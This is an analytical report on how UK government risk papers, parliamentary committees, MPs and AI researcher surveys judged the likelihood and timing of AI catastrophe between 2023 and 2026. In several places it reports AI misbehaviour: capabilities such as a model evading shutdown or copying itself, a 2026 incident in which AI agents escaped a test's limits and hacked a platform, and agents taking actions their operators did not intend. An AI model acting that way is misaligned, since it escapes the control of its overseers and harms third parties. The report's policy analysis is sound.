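| Likelihood | Not ruled out; "very low" according to many experts | "Very low" to many experts, a "real possibility" to many others | "Most unlikely" | None given |
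| Timing | No date | No date | No date, but no need to worry "right now" | No date for extinction; two years for fraud and cyberattacks |
| Stated confidence | Low, with no expert consensus | Low, "hotly disputed" | Low, with "a real debate" | None given |
| Proposed remedy | Options, including compulsory reporting and assessments | More research and international cooperation | Government testing, an expert panel, no rush to regulate | Contradictory on regulation |

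Sunak kept the two most important qualifications, that the danger was unlikely and that experts disagreed about it. He left out the conditions that would have to be met before it could arise, which had helped explain why many experts thought it unlikely. He also left out GO-Science's warning that many of the people who claimed AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and that commercial incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private.

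The speech cited the developers' warnings as a reason to take the risk seriously. This does not quite contradict GO-Science, which was discussing claims that AGI was near, not claims that it was dangerous. But the same people often made both claims, and listeners would have benefited from knowing about the conflict of interest.

### "Insufficient evidence to rule out" as an argument

In its best-known phrase, GO-Science said only that nobody could rule out that future systems could pose an existential threat. This describes the evidence without estimating a probability, and it would be true whether the chance of extinction were one in two or one in a billion. Officials hedged it further with the words "could" and "threat".

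Probably no evidence would have let GO-Science rule the threat out in 2023, because the systems in question did not exist. Its staff also pointed out that there were no universally agreed tests for the systems' most dangerous characteristics, or for qualities such as controllability that might make them safe. The sentence would therefore have been true almost whatever the experts knew, so it was safe for officials to write but not very informative.

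The same evidence would also have supported the reverse statement, that there was insufficient evidence to conclude that future AI would pose an existential threat. Both statements are accurate, but GO-Science's version puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk rather than on those who warn of it.

Huw Price put the burden on those who dismiss the risk because of the scale of the possible loss. GO-Science did so because of the "significant uncertainty" of predicting AI, which is a weaker reason on its own. Officials could have written just as accurately that nobody can rule out advanced AI preventing a catastrophe, for example by stopping a pandemic. To justify acting on uncertainty, they also needed a claim about what is at stake and the downsides of precautions.

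The phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out" gives some support to cheap precautions but very little to expensive ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that extinction counts as a loss of £100 trillion. Judged by expected value, a research programme costing £100 million is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in a million. A ban on advanced AI that cost the economy £1 trillion would have to lower it by more than one in 100. The phrase does not establish that either policy would lower the risk enough, but it is much easier to believe that the programme would than that the ban would.

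In the discussion paper, government officials concluded that the risks required further research "regardless of likelihood". That goes too far as a general rule, because nobody would fund research into a risk known to be one in a trillion. It is more reasonable when credible experts disagree about the probability and the research is cheap compared with the possible loss.

GO-Science's claim also has more content than its wording suggests, because GO-Science lists dangerous abilities that researchers can test for, such as a model evading shutdown or copying itself to another computer. AISI later built tests for some of these abilities. The results cannot rule extinction in or out, but they can show whether the conditions for it are becoming easier to meet.

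### Did the papers moderate the claim or lend it authority?

The papers were clearly more moderate than May's extinction statement and the joint statement from Downing Street. GO-Science added the sceptics' view, the conditions and the commercial interests. It wrote that work on today's harms would be good preparation for some future ones, and that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

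The October papers toned down what campaigners and companies were saying about existential threat, but not what the government had said before. In its March 2023 white paper, the government had called the probability low. In October, GO-Science attributed that judgement to "many experts" and said for itself only that the evidence could not rule the threat out. GO-Science may simply have been more careful about what it could support.

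The argument that the papers lent authority to speculation is strongest when applied to how the government presented them. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the press release for the launch, described the three papers as parts of one report that drew on sources "including UK intelligence assessments". In it, Michelle Donelan called the publication a watershed and said that Britain was the first country to "formally summarise" the risks of AI. But two of the three papers came with statements that they were not government policy.

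In his speech, Sunak also said that the analysis included an assessment by the intelligence community, then listed the risks in order, from weapons and crime to superintelligence. Of the three papers, only the one on risks to 2025 lists intelligence assessments among its sources, and it does not discuss superintelligence. Listeners could easily have concluded from the speech that the intelligence agencies had examined the risk of losing control of a superintelligent machine and found grounds for concern. The agencies may hold unpublished views on the subject, but the published papers contain no evidence that they supported the extinction claim.

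A defender of the government could reply that officials had to discuss the claim, because world-famous scientists had made it, Downing Street had already put its name to the phrase "existential threats", and an official survey of AI risk that ignored extinction would have looked evasive. This is a good defence of GO-Science's passage, but a weaker one of a press release that merged three papers with very different sources, since ministers could easily have described them separately.

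### How scientists reacted

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* collected 22 responses to the speech and the papers. The centre is a British press office that gathers expert comments for journalists. The responses show how differently well-informed people could read the same documents on the day. They are not a survey of scientists, since the contributors chose to comment and several worked in business or professional bodies. Fifteen of the 22 had not replied to the centre's request to declare their interests.

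Brent Mittelstadt and Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, both read the papers as a retreat from talk of extinction. Mittelstadt, who had complained in May about science fiction presented as science, was relieved to find more in them about known, near-term risks than he had expected. Ramchurn thought government thinking was moving away from existential risk and towards "more real risks" such as misuse.

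Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded a company that works on controlling AI, read them almost the opposite way. He said the government had made "the bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. He cited a page of the discussion paper, but officials had written there about reduced human control and called the subject controversial. He also said his company was making progress on the problem, which makes his comment an example of the commercial interest that GO-Science had described.

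Others disagreed about the risk itself. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, who had contributed to research cited in the discussion paper, said the risks were "not over-hyped" and that safeguards had to be in place well before superintelligence looked certain. Mike Cook of King's College London thought Sunak's "emotive claims" about terrorism and extinction distracted from existing harms. Officials had also cited research by Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath, who argued that language models had no unexpected reasoning abilities and that people could use them without fear of an existential threat. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, whom GO-Science had consulted, praised the papers as a summary of research but considered extinction far less likely than disruption to jobs.

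The commentators were closer to agreement on regulation. Madabushi welcomed the decision not to hurry, but it was criticised by at least five others, who disagreed more with the government's response than with its estimate of the risk. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought existential risks were "certainly not imminent" but still wanted talks on regulation to begin at once, because international agreements take so long. Mittelstadt objected to Sunak's argument that nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't fully understand. He pointed out that researchers knew a good deal about AI's effects, and that Europe had passed data protection rules in 1995, long before the technology of 2023 existed.

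Wheeler and Cook also corrected Sunak's claim that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. Wheeler replied that companies already hired outside testers, and Cook said that many public bodies and research groups were scrutinising AI systems. Sunak's claim was more defensible if he meant thorough testing of unreleased models, which outsiders could do only if the companies gave them access, but he did not say so.

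### How the forecasts turned out

The intelligence-based paper contains the forecasts that are easiest to check, because it gives a date and defines its terms. It says generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, which on its scale meant a 25–35% chance. That seems to have been right. In December 2025 ministers were still measuring progress by the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete unaided. That length was growing fast, but AI remained well short of full automation.

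The forecast soon stopped being useful. By July 2026, existing models could mount sophisticated cyberattacks, according to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026). A government department that had planned only for the risks up to 2025 would have had little time to adjust. One correct forecast also can't show that 25–35% was the right figure, since an estimate of 5% would have looked just as good.

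The authors also thought it unlikely that progress would slow before 2025. The evidence supports their view, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing from November 2023, recorded rapid gains in several areas. GO-Science had cited an estimate that AI developers' demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026, which could have slowed them down. If a shortage did arrive, it did not stop progress in AI's cyber abilities.

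Other forecasts about cyberattacks are harder to judge. One was that AI would make attacks faster, larger and more effective. The NCSC handled far more nationally significant incidents in 2025, but its total does not show how many involved AI or would have happened without it. Another was that criminals were less likely to succeed in using AI to create new kinds of malware. Checking this would require knowing how criminals wrote their programs, which they seldom explain.

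The evidence better fits the prediction that generative AI would amplify existing risks more than it would create new ones. In April 2026, ministers were still recommending conventional precautions against AI-powered cyberattacks.

The report said that by 2026 synthetic media, meaning images, sound, video or text made by AI, "could comprise a large proportion of online content" and might erode trust in government. It did not define "a large proportion" or explain how to measure it, and because it said only "could", the forecast would be accurate at almost any level. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* reports that an expert review backed by more than 30 countries found increasing concern in 2026 about deepfakes, cyberattacks and biological weapons. But experts' concern does not measure how much online content is fake, or how far people have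 stopped trusting the government because of it.

The paper's most confident forecast was that threats nobody had anticipated were almost certain to emerge, which could hardly fail to happen. The forecast is a sensible reason to keep some money and staff in reserve, but it doesn't help in deciding what to prepare for.

The more speculative discussion paper says that future systems might carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and it expresses particular concern about AI that could replicate itself. The intelligence-based paper deals mainly with people who use AI to do harm and says little about AI systems acting on their own. In 2023 officials discussed loss of control mostly as a distant and disputed possibility, but by October 2026 a limited form of it, AI agents breaking into computer systems, had become a subject for a cyber security bill.

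## Did Parliament's committees think the government had the balance right?

In February 2024 a House of Lords committee told ministers that they were paying too much attention to extreme AI risks. In autumn 2026 two other parliamentary committees told ministers to do more about AI risk, and both wanted a new law and a new regulator. By then AI had become far more capable. The government had also shifted its emphasis from safety to growth, so the later committees were responding to a different imbalance.

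### The Commons science committee

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), came out on 31 August, two months before the Bletchley summit. It named twelve challenges for AI governance and listed the existential challenge last, after problems such as bias, privacy and copyright. The order is weak evidence of priority, and the MPs did want governments to protect national security if AI might threaten human life. But they were wary of the more dramatic claims. According to The IPKat's *UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI* (2023), a blog post by a witness who had given evidence on copyright, they wrote that people should not see AI as magic or as something that creates sentient machines capable of self-improvement.

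The MPs worried more about speed, fearing that regulation would fall irretrievably behind innovation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023). They asked ministers to commit to a "tightly focused" AI law in the King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's bills for the coming session. With an election approaching, they warned that Britain might otherwise have no such law until the end of 2025, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

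The King's Speech contained no AI bill, so the MPs already knew the government's position on legislation when its formal reply came nine days later, on 16 November. Ministers did take up a request to look for gaps in regulators' powers. In February 2024, Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, welcomed that work and the government's fuller plans for regulation.

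The committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved, and addressed it to whoever won the election. The MPs revisited the same twelve challenges. They still thought it right to regulate AI sector by sector, as they said in their press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Their position on legislation was more conditional than before. They wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if it found that regulators lacked the powers to protect the public, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. They were also concerned by suggestions that AISI could not access some developers' models before release.

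Labour won the election after promising to regulate the most powerful models. In November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI, almost a year after the date in the MPs' warning.

### How likely did the Lords think disaster was?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was the most specific of the committees about likelihood. Its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) covers the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and focuses on the following three years. The report uses a scale of harm from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, and treats existential risk as a separate category.

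| | Immediate security risks | Catastrophic risk | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | From a few deaths up to about 200, or up to hundreds of millions of pounds | More than 1,000 UK deaths, or tens of billions of pounds | A global threat to human life |
| Likelihood and timing | The most immediate concern for the next three years | "Not likely" within three years, but possible | "Almost certain" not to happen within three years, "highly likely" not to within ten |
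| Proposed remedy | Faster work on cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation | Compulsory safety tests and a search for warning signs | Monitoring |

The peers expected AI to make existing crimes easier and cheaper at first. Lyric Jain, who ran a company that counters disinformation, told them that Russia's online campaign during the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million. He said a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

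They described three plausible routes to a catastrophe. A model might help terrorists or a hostile state make and release a biological or chemical agent. More advanced models might carry out destructive cyberattacks with little human help. A model connected to water, gas or electricity systems might suddenly fail, and engineers might struggle to fix it because nobody fully understands how such models reach their answers.

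The peers were more troubled by the lack of agreed warning signs than by the probability of a catastrophe. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told them that experts understood the warning signs of a pandemic, but "we do not have that spelled out" for the more catastrophic AI risks. The peers called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked AISI to publish an assessment of how a catastrophe could happen and what the warning signs would be. Despite their reputation as sceptics, they also wanted compulsory tests for high-risk models, because relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve".

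They were blunter about existential risk, calling the wider concerns "exaggerated" in their summary and writing that these must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. In the main text they more carefully described the risk as a "remote chance" and accepted that the government had a duty to monitor every possibility.

The peers' probability terms do not match well on the scale in the government's October 2023 paper. On that scale, a remote chance is at most 5%, but something "highly likely" not to happen still has a 10–20% chance of happening. They gave no percentages in this passage, so it is unclear which figure is closer to what they meant.

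### The evidence behind the estimates

The peers heard from 41 people in person. Nineteen came from companies, investors, a law firm or trade associations, and eight held university posts. Five spoke for the government, four for regulators and three for research or innovation institutes. Only two came from think tanks or civil society: Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Paul Triolo of CSIS in Washington. The written evidence ran to more than 900 pages and came from a wider range of contributors, including journalists, authors and charities.

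The peers cited written evidence from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, DSIT and the Royal Academy of Engineering, as well as one hearing, to support their view that a catastrophe was unlikely within three years. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were developing the models in question, and DSIT was the department whose policy the peers were examining. They may all have been right, but this evidence was not an independent check on what the companies and the government believed.

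At that hearing, Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models, said he did "not see a strong existential risk" from them. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, said language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, an ability he thought a system would need to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to solve such problems.

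Russell's answer is poor support for a confident ten-year forecast, since it leaves open a solution within ten years. The peers also cited surveys from DSIT's 2023 discussion paper, in which some respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Human-level AI would not necessarily pose an existential threat, so the surveys do not show how likely such a threat is. The committee relied largely on its own judgement in concluding that an existential threat was highly likely not to arise within a decade.

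The peers wrote that "several stakeholders" saw existential risk as a distraction from AI's immediate risks or its opportunities, citing a lawyer at Clifford Chance, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a company called Kairoi. A venture capital firm may have a financial interest in light regulation. The peers knew that organisations might exaggerate or play down risks for their own benefit, and they warned of "regulatory capture". They also examined the case of Ian Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies before he led the taskforce. They found no suggestion of a link between his investments and changes in policy, but asked the government to be more open about how it handled conflicts of interest.

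### Had the government shifted too far towards safety?

The peers thought the government's attention was moving "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". They supported this with a timeline of 2023, which showed the taskforce's mission narrowing to safety by November. Over the summer the government also disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on growth and adoption, and the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

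Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told them the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought work on skills, adoption and help for disrupted industries was slipping. Dame Angela McLean disagreed, and said the work remained balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, conceded that the tone had veered between innovation and risk. He said ministers had disbanded the two advisory bodies to be more agile, not because they had lost interest in responsible innovation.

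Spending figures in the Lords' own report support McLean. The government planned to give AISI about £400 million by the end of the decade. In 2023 alone it announced £1.4 billion for a supercomputer and other research computing, which would help universities and businesses much more than safety testers. The criticism of a "pivot" therefore fits the government's speeches, summit and choice of advisers better than its spending. The peers asked ministers to change their "political rhetoric and attention" as well as their funding priorities. They also recommended that AISI appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers, alongside security experts.

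The committee also argued, on practical grounds, that Britain could not lead on AI safety for long without companies and universities that could train and keep technical experts. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, worried that the country would miss an "AI goldrush", according to Whittaker's *Large language models and generative AI*, a law firm's summary.

### Which recommendations had any effect?

The government replied to the Lords on 2 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's web page for the inquiry, *Large language models*. Sunak called a general election within three weeks and lost it, so the recommendations passed to ministers who had not written the reply. Later events are therefore a better test of the recommendations' influence than the reply is.

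The new government did become more positive about opportunities and published a plan to expand the use of AI, though it had its own reasons to want economic growth. In October 2025, a witness complained to another committee that the plan contained "little action on mitigating AI risks", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

AISI's tests partly filled the gap, but they do not amount to an agreed set of warning signs for a catastrophe, with thresholds at which ministers should act.

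Ministers did not make safety testing compulsory, and in late 2026 AISI still depended on the companies' cooperation, the arrangement the peers had called naïve. The peers had "even deeper concerns" about copyright, which also remained in dispute. The same committee returned to the subject in March 2026 and blamed the problem on widespread unlicensed use of protected works rather than on outdated law, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026).

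Some peers had wanted the committee's report to prompt more concern about risk. In a November 2024 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Lord Strasburger said he was "deeply worried" about the breakneck pace of development without meaningful regulation.

### How the Lords' forecasts have aged

The Lords' three-year period ends in February 2027. None of the AI incidents that ministers and committees described in 2026 came close to 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. At the end of November 2026, with about two months left, the peers' judgement on catastrophic risk looked likely to hold.

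Their account of the technology went out of date much sooner. In early 2024 they wrote that there did not yet seem to be AI agents that could move around the internet with some independence and carry out sophisticated attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Dame Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, described the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister.

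The minister gave Parliament a similar account in a written statement on 7 September, Narayan (2026), *Artificial intelligence update*. He reported that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks become about twelve times longer in 18 months. He said the newest models were well ahead of this trend. He also said that AI agents had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement, and had taken serious actions that their operators did not intend.

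These incidents don't fit the Lords' main expectation for the three years, that AI would mostly help people commit familiar crimes. In the cases Narayan described, the people running the agents had no criminal purpose. The peers had listed loss of control as a general threat, but not as an immediate one.

The Lords' ten-year forecast runs until early 2034, so it is too soon to say whether it was right. Some of the reasoning behind it has weakened, because Russell had said AI lacked long-term planning and agents can now complete long tasks. Working for several days on a cyber exercise is still far from planning to overcome human resistance, but anyone repeating the forecast today would need new evidence. In November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee that AISI believed AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to control it, but was highly uncertain.

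### What committees asked for in 2025 and 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, began an inquiry in July 2025 and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee was mainly concerned with harms that AI was already causing, such as sexualised deepfakes, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flagged workers for discipline without good reason.

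The committee called for an AI bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses, stricter duties for higher-risk systems and a single AI regulator. At least 13 existing regulators had responsibilities related to AI, but none was dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in the press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) that Britain was "unprepared to deal with" the consequences of AI. The government had two months to respond.

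Ten days before that report, Onwurah had asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. (She also questioned a new post at Anthropic for Matt Clifford, who had given evidence to her committee in 2023 as Sunak's representative for the summit.)

In November a third committee, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, considered loss of control as well as misuse. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of any legal power to examine models, make companies report incidents or stop a dangerous release. The MPs wrote that the most capable models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". In their summary they relied on recent incidents and missing powers, and gave no probability or date for a catastrophe.

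A House of Commons select committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under the committee's plan, a new regulator, separate from AISI, could pause high-risk training and block the release of a model. Ministers would use technical evidence from AISI to decide how much risk society should accept.

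Committees were therefore pressing ministers to worry more than in 2024, or at least to act more forcefully. The comparison is limited because different committees were writing about different subjects, and the Lords committee had not published a new estimate of existential risk. The committees' recommendations had also changed less than their tone. In 2024 the Lords committee already wanted compulsory tests for the most dangerous models, even though it called talk of extinction exaggerated.

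*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, noted continuing disputes about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A law requiring companies to report incidents does not depend on settling those disputes, which may help explain why committees with such different concerns made similar recommendations.

### Company witnesses under closer questioning

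Companies continued to give evidence, but committees relied less on their assurances. The human rights committee heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta as well as academics, campaigners and regulators, and took advice from Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics. It concluded that large developers had far too much freedom to pass legal responsibility to the businesses that use their systems.

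At the business committee's hearing in October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic first described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards heard from AISI and government officials, as the committee reported in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies said they would not release unsafe models. The MPs were not satisfied, because each company used its own definition of safe and judged for itself whether its models met it.

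Former employees have their own biases, and people who resign over safety are unlikely to represent everyone who worked there. But they had seen how the companies tested their models, which few academics or campaigners had. MPs could check the companies' statements against this evidence. The Lords had largely lacked such evidence when they judged a catastrophe unlikely within three years.

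## Do policymakers and technical experts see AI risk differently?

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. It is much less clear whether British politicians as a group see the risk differently from researchers. Pollsters have mostly asked MPs about regulators, growth and which arguments they find persuasive, while surveys of researchers have covered their worries and probability estimates.

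### What MPs told pollsters

In May 2023 YouGov surveyed 108 MPs for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Ministers had decided two months earlier to leave AI to existing regulators, but Verdict reported that only 6% of the MPs thought these regulators had the skills or expertise to govern it, and 69% lacked confidence in them.

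Boyd-Wallis reported in *We can’t base artificial intelligence laws off of the risks* that only 14% of the MPs polled would have put growth and innovation before the safety of citizens and society. He presented the poll as his own organisation's research and urged Sunak to resist calls for regulation "based on assumed risks". But the results he gave don't show which risks the MPs had in mind. An MP could doubt regulators' expertise because of biased credit scoring and have no opinion about human extinction. At least one of their worries was about something already happening, as Carter reported in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

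A random sample of 108 out of 650 MPs would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. YouGov finished polling on 31 May, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so the poll measured MPs' opinions before most of that year's argument about existential risk.

For the more recent *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), Teneo, which advises companies on communications, looked for the arguments that would win support for AI. In January 2026 the polling company Yonder showed 102 MPs six arguments against increasing the use of AI in Britain and asked which "would be most persuasive to MPs". The next month another pollster, FocalData, asked 502 British technology workers which argument would be most likely to persuade MPs to oppose a bigger role for AI.

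| Argument against AI | MPs | Technology workers |
|---|---|---|
| It helps fraudsters, child abusers and hostile states | 31% | 21% |
| It is outpacing regulation and may do large-scale or irreversible harm | 29% | 23% |
| It will destroy middle-income jobs | 17% | 19% |
| It threatens the creative industries | 10% | 11% |
| It uses too much electricity and other resources | 8% | 9% |
| It enables mass surveillance and reproduces bias | 5% | 17% |

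The MPs were predicting what would sway their colleagues, although Teneo describes their answers as their own concerns. An MP who worries most about bias might still choose the argument about fraud. The second argument also combines several ideas, so an MP could pick it out of frustration with slow regulation without believing that irreversible harm is likely.

Teneo concluded that the technology industry misreads politicians. The evidence on this question is fairly weak, because only the workers who chose fraud were counted as right, although the gap between fraud and irreversible harm was about two MPs. However, the workers did underestimate how strongly MPs would respond to arguments about safety and security, and they greatly overestimated the appeal of arguments about surveillance and bias.

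These workers are not a sample of AI experts either. FocalData included helpdesk and marketing staff as well as engineers, and 81% of the sample managed other people or held a more senior post. Three-quarters agreed that "even top decision-makers like MPs don't really understand AI", which fits what MPs had said about themselves in 2023. Two-thirds thought people would be more worried about AI if they understood what it could do. This was the closest Teneo came to asking the workers how dangerous they thought AI was.

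Yonder also asked MPs which reassurance about AI would be most persuasive. A third chose the argument that AI is more likely to support jobs than replace them, and a quarter chose keeping a human involved in important decisions. Only 10% chose the testing of advanced models by AISI (the questionnaire used its old name), which is the government's main source of technical evidence on AI risk.

### Why two surveys of researchers seem to contradict each other

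*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) found that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In results published in September 2026, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016, found that half of researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the AI Impacts survey in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

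| | O'Donovan and colleagues | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | University College London (UCL), with public research funding | AI Impacts |
| Date of survey | June–July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Researchers invited | 99,516 authors of papers in an online archive | 19,874 addresses of authors from six leading AI conferences and journals |
| Response rate | 7.6% | 10% |
| Responses analysed | 4,260 | 1,580 |
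| Question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | How likely are future advances in AI to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment? |
| Result | 3% named existential risk | Median 10%, average 18% |

Both results can be true, since a researcher may think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry more about deepfakes in this year's election. This is a little odd, because a 10% chance of extinction would be worse than almost anything else on the list. Some people may have given AI Impacts a round number because it asked for one, without holding a settled belief.

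The 3% figure depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team read 3,718 free-text responses and gave each up to three of 51 labels. "Existential risk" was one label, but related concerns were also counted under "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1%). The five labels add up to about 12%, or somewhat less if some answers had more than one of them. The most common worry, malicious use, had a similar share, at 10.6%. The combined share is still a small minority, but it makes the 3% result less striking.

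The AI Impacts median is also sensitive to small changes in opinion. It doubled from 5% in the 2023 survey, but a small shift among researchers in the middle could have moved it from 5% to 10%, because people tend to choose round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, only 51% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or higher. The average is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

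How each team found its respondents may also have affected the results. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts' 2023 survey left out conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard" were more likely to reply, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. The 2024 survey's six sources also left out the ethics conferences she named. AI Impacts thought it had probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research. More than three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Over 90% of the researchers UCL invited, and about 90% of those AI Impacts invited, did not take part.

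The two surveys agree much more closely where their questions are similar. When the UCL team offered a list of possible harms, 77% of researchers chose misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime, according to Tech Brew (2025). AI Impacts asked how worrying various developments would be over the next 30 years. False information again came first, with 83% of respondents substantially or extremely concerned about it, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

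Of the researchers in the UCL survey, 54% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, summarised the overall finding as "Researchers do not speak with one voice". The UCL team found no substantial difference between its British respondents and the rest on any major issue.

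### When and how fast

Experts disagree about timing at least as much as about danger. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. But they gave a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. Most occupations would presumably not take another 56 years to automate once machines could do every task better and more cheaply, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference. A minister asking how long Britain has to prepare could get two very different answers from the same survey.

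The earlier date might also reflect an old habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that people have tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. The 2042 date was 18 years away in December 2024, within that range. But in 2016 researchers had given a date 45 years ahead, so habit can't explain the whole change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025), the paper on the 2023 survey, also cautions that experts in AI research are not necessarily good at forecasting its progress.

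O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of an international association of AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. A researcher could hold both opinions by expecting AGI to come from a new method. The UCL team did not define AGI, so respondents may have interpreted the term differently.

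AI Impacts also asked researchers what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. About a third (34%) wanted faster development, another 34% wanted slower, and 29% preferred the current speed. Opinion may have changed since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The results do not establish a trend because the questions differ, and a person can favour slowing the most advanced models while wanting faster progress in medical AI. Still, both large surveys date from 2024, well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it would be a mistake to treat them as expert opinion in late 2026.

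The Forecasting Research Institute tries to measure changes of opinion more reliably by repeatedly questioning the same panel of AI experts, along with experienced forecasters and members of the public. It also checks how accurate their answers were. In spring 2026 it asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. This question is more precise than AI Impacts' because people can count deaths but may disagree about what "severe disempowerment" means.

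The institute's results on AI progress suggest caution about counting company heads as experts, because its median expert expected considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Members of the public expected even less, and their forecasts were lower than the experts' on 71% of the questions. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

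### Estimates from people inside the companies

The most alarming figures in the press often come from individual researchers at AI companies. Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. This is much more pessimistic than the AI Impacts median, though the percentages look similar, because AI Impacts set no deadline in its main question and also counted permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

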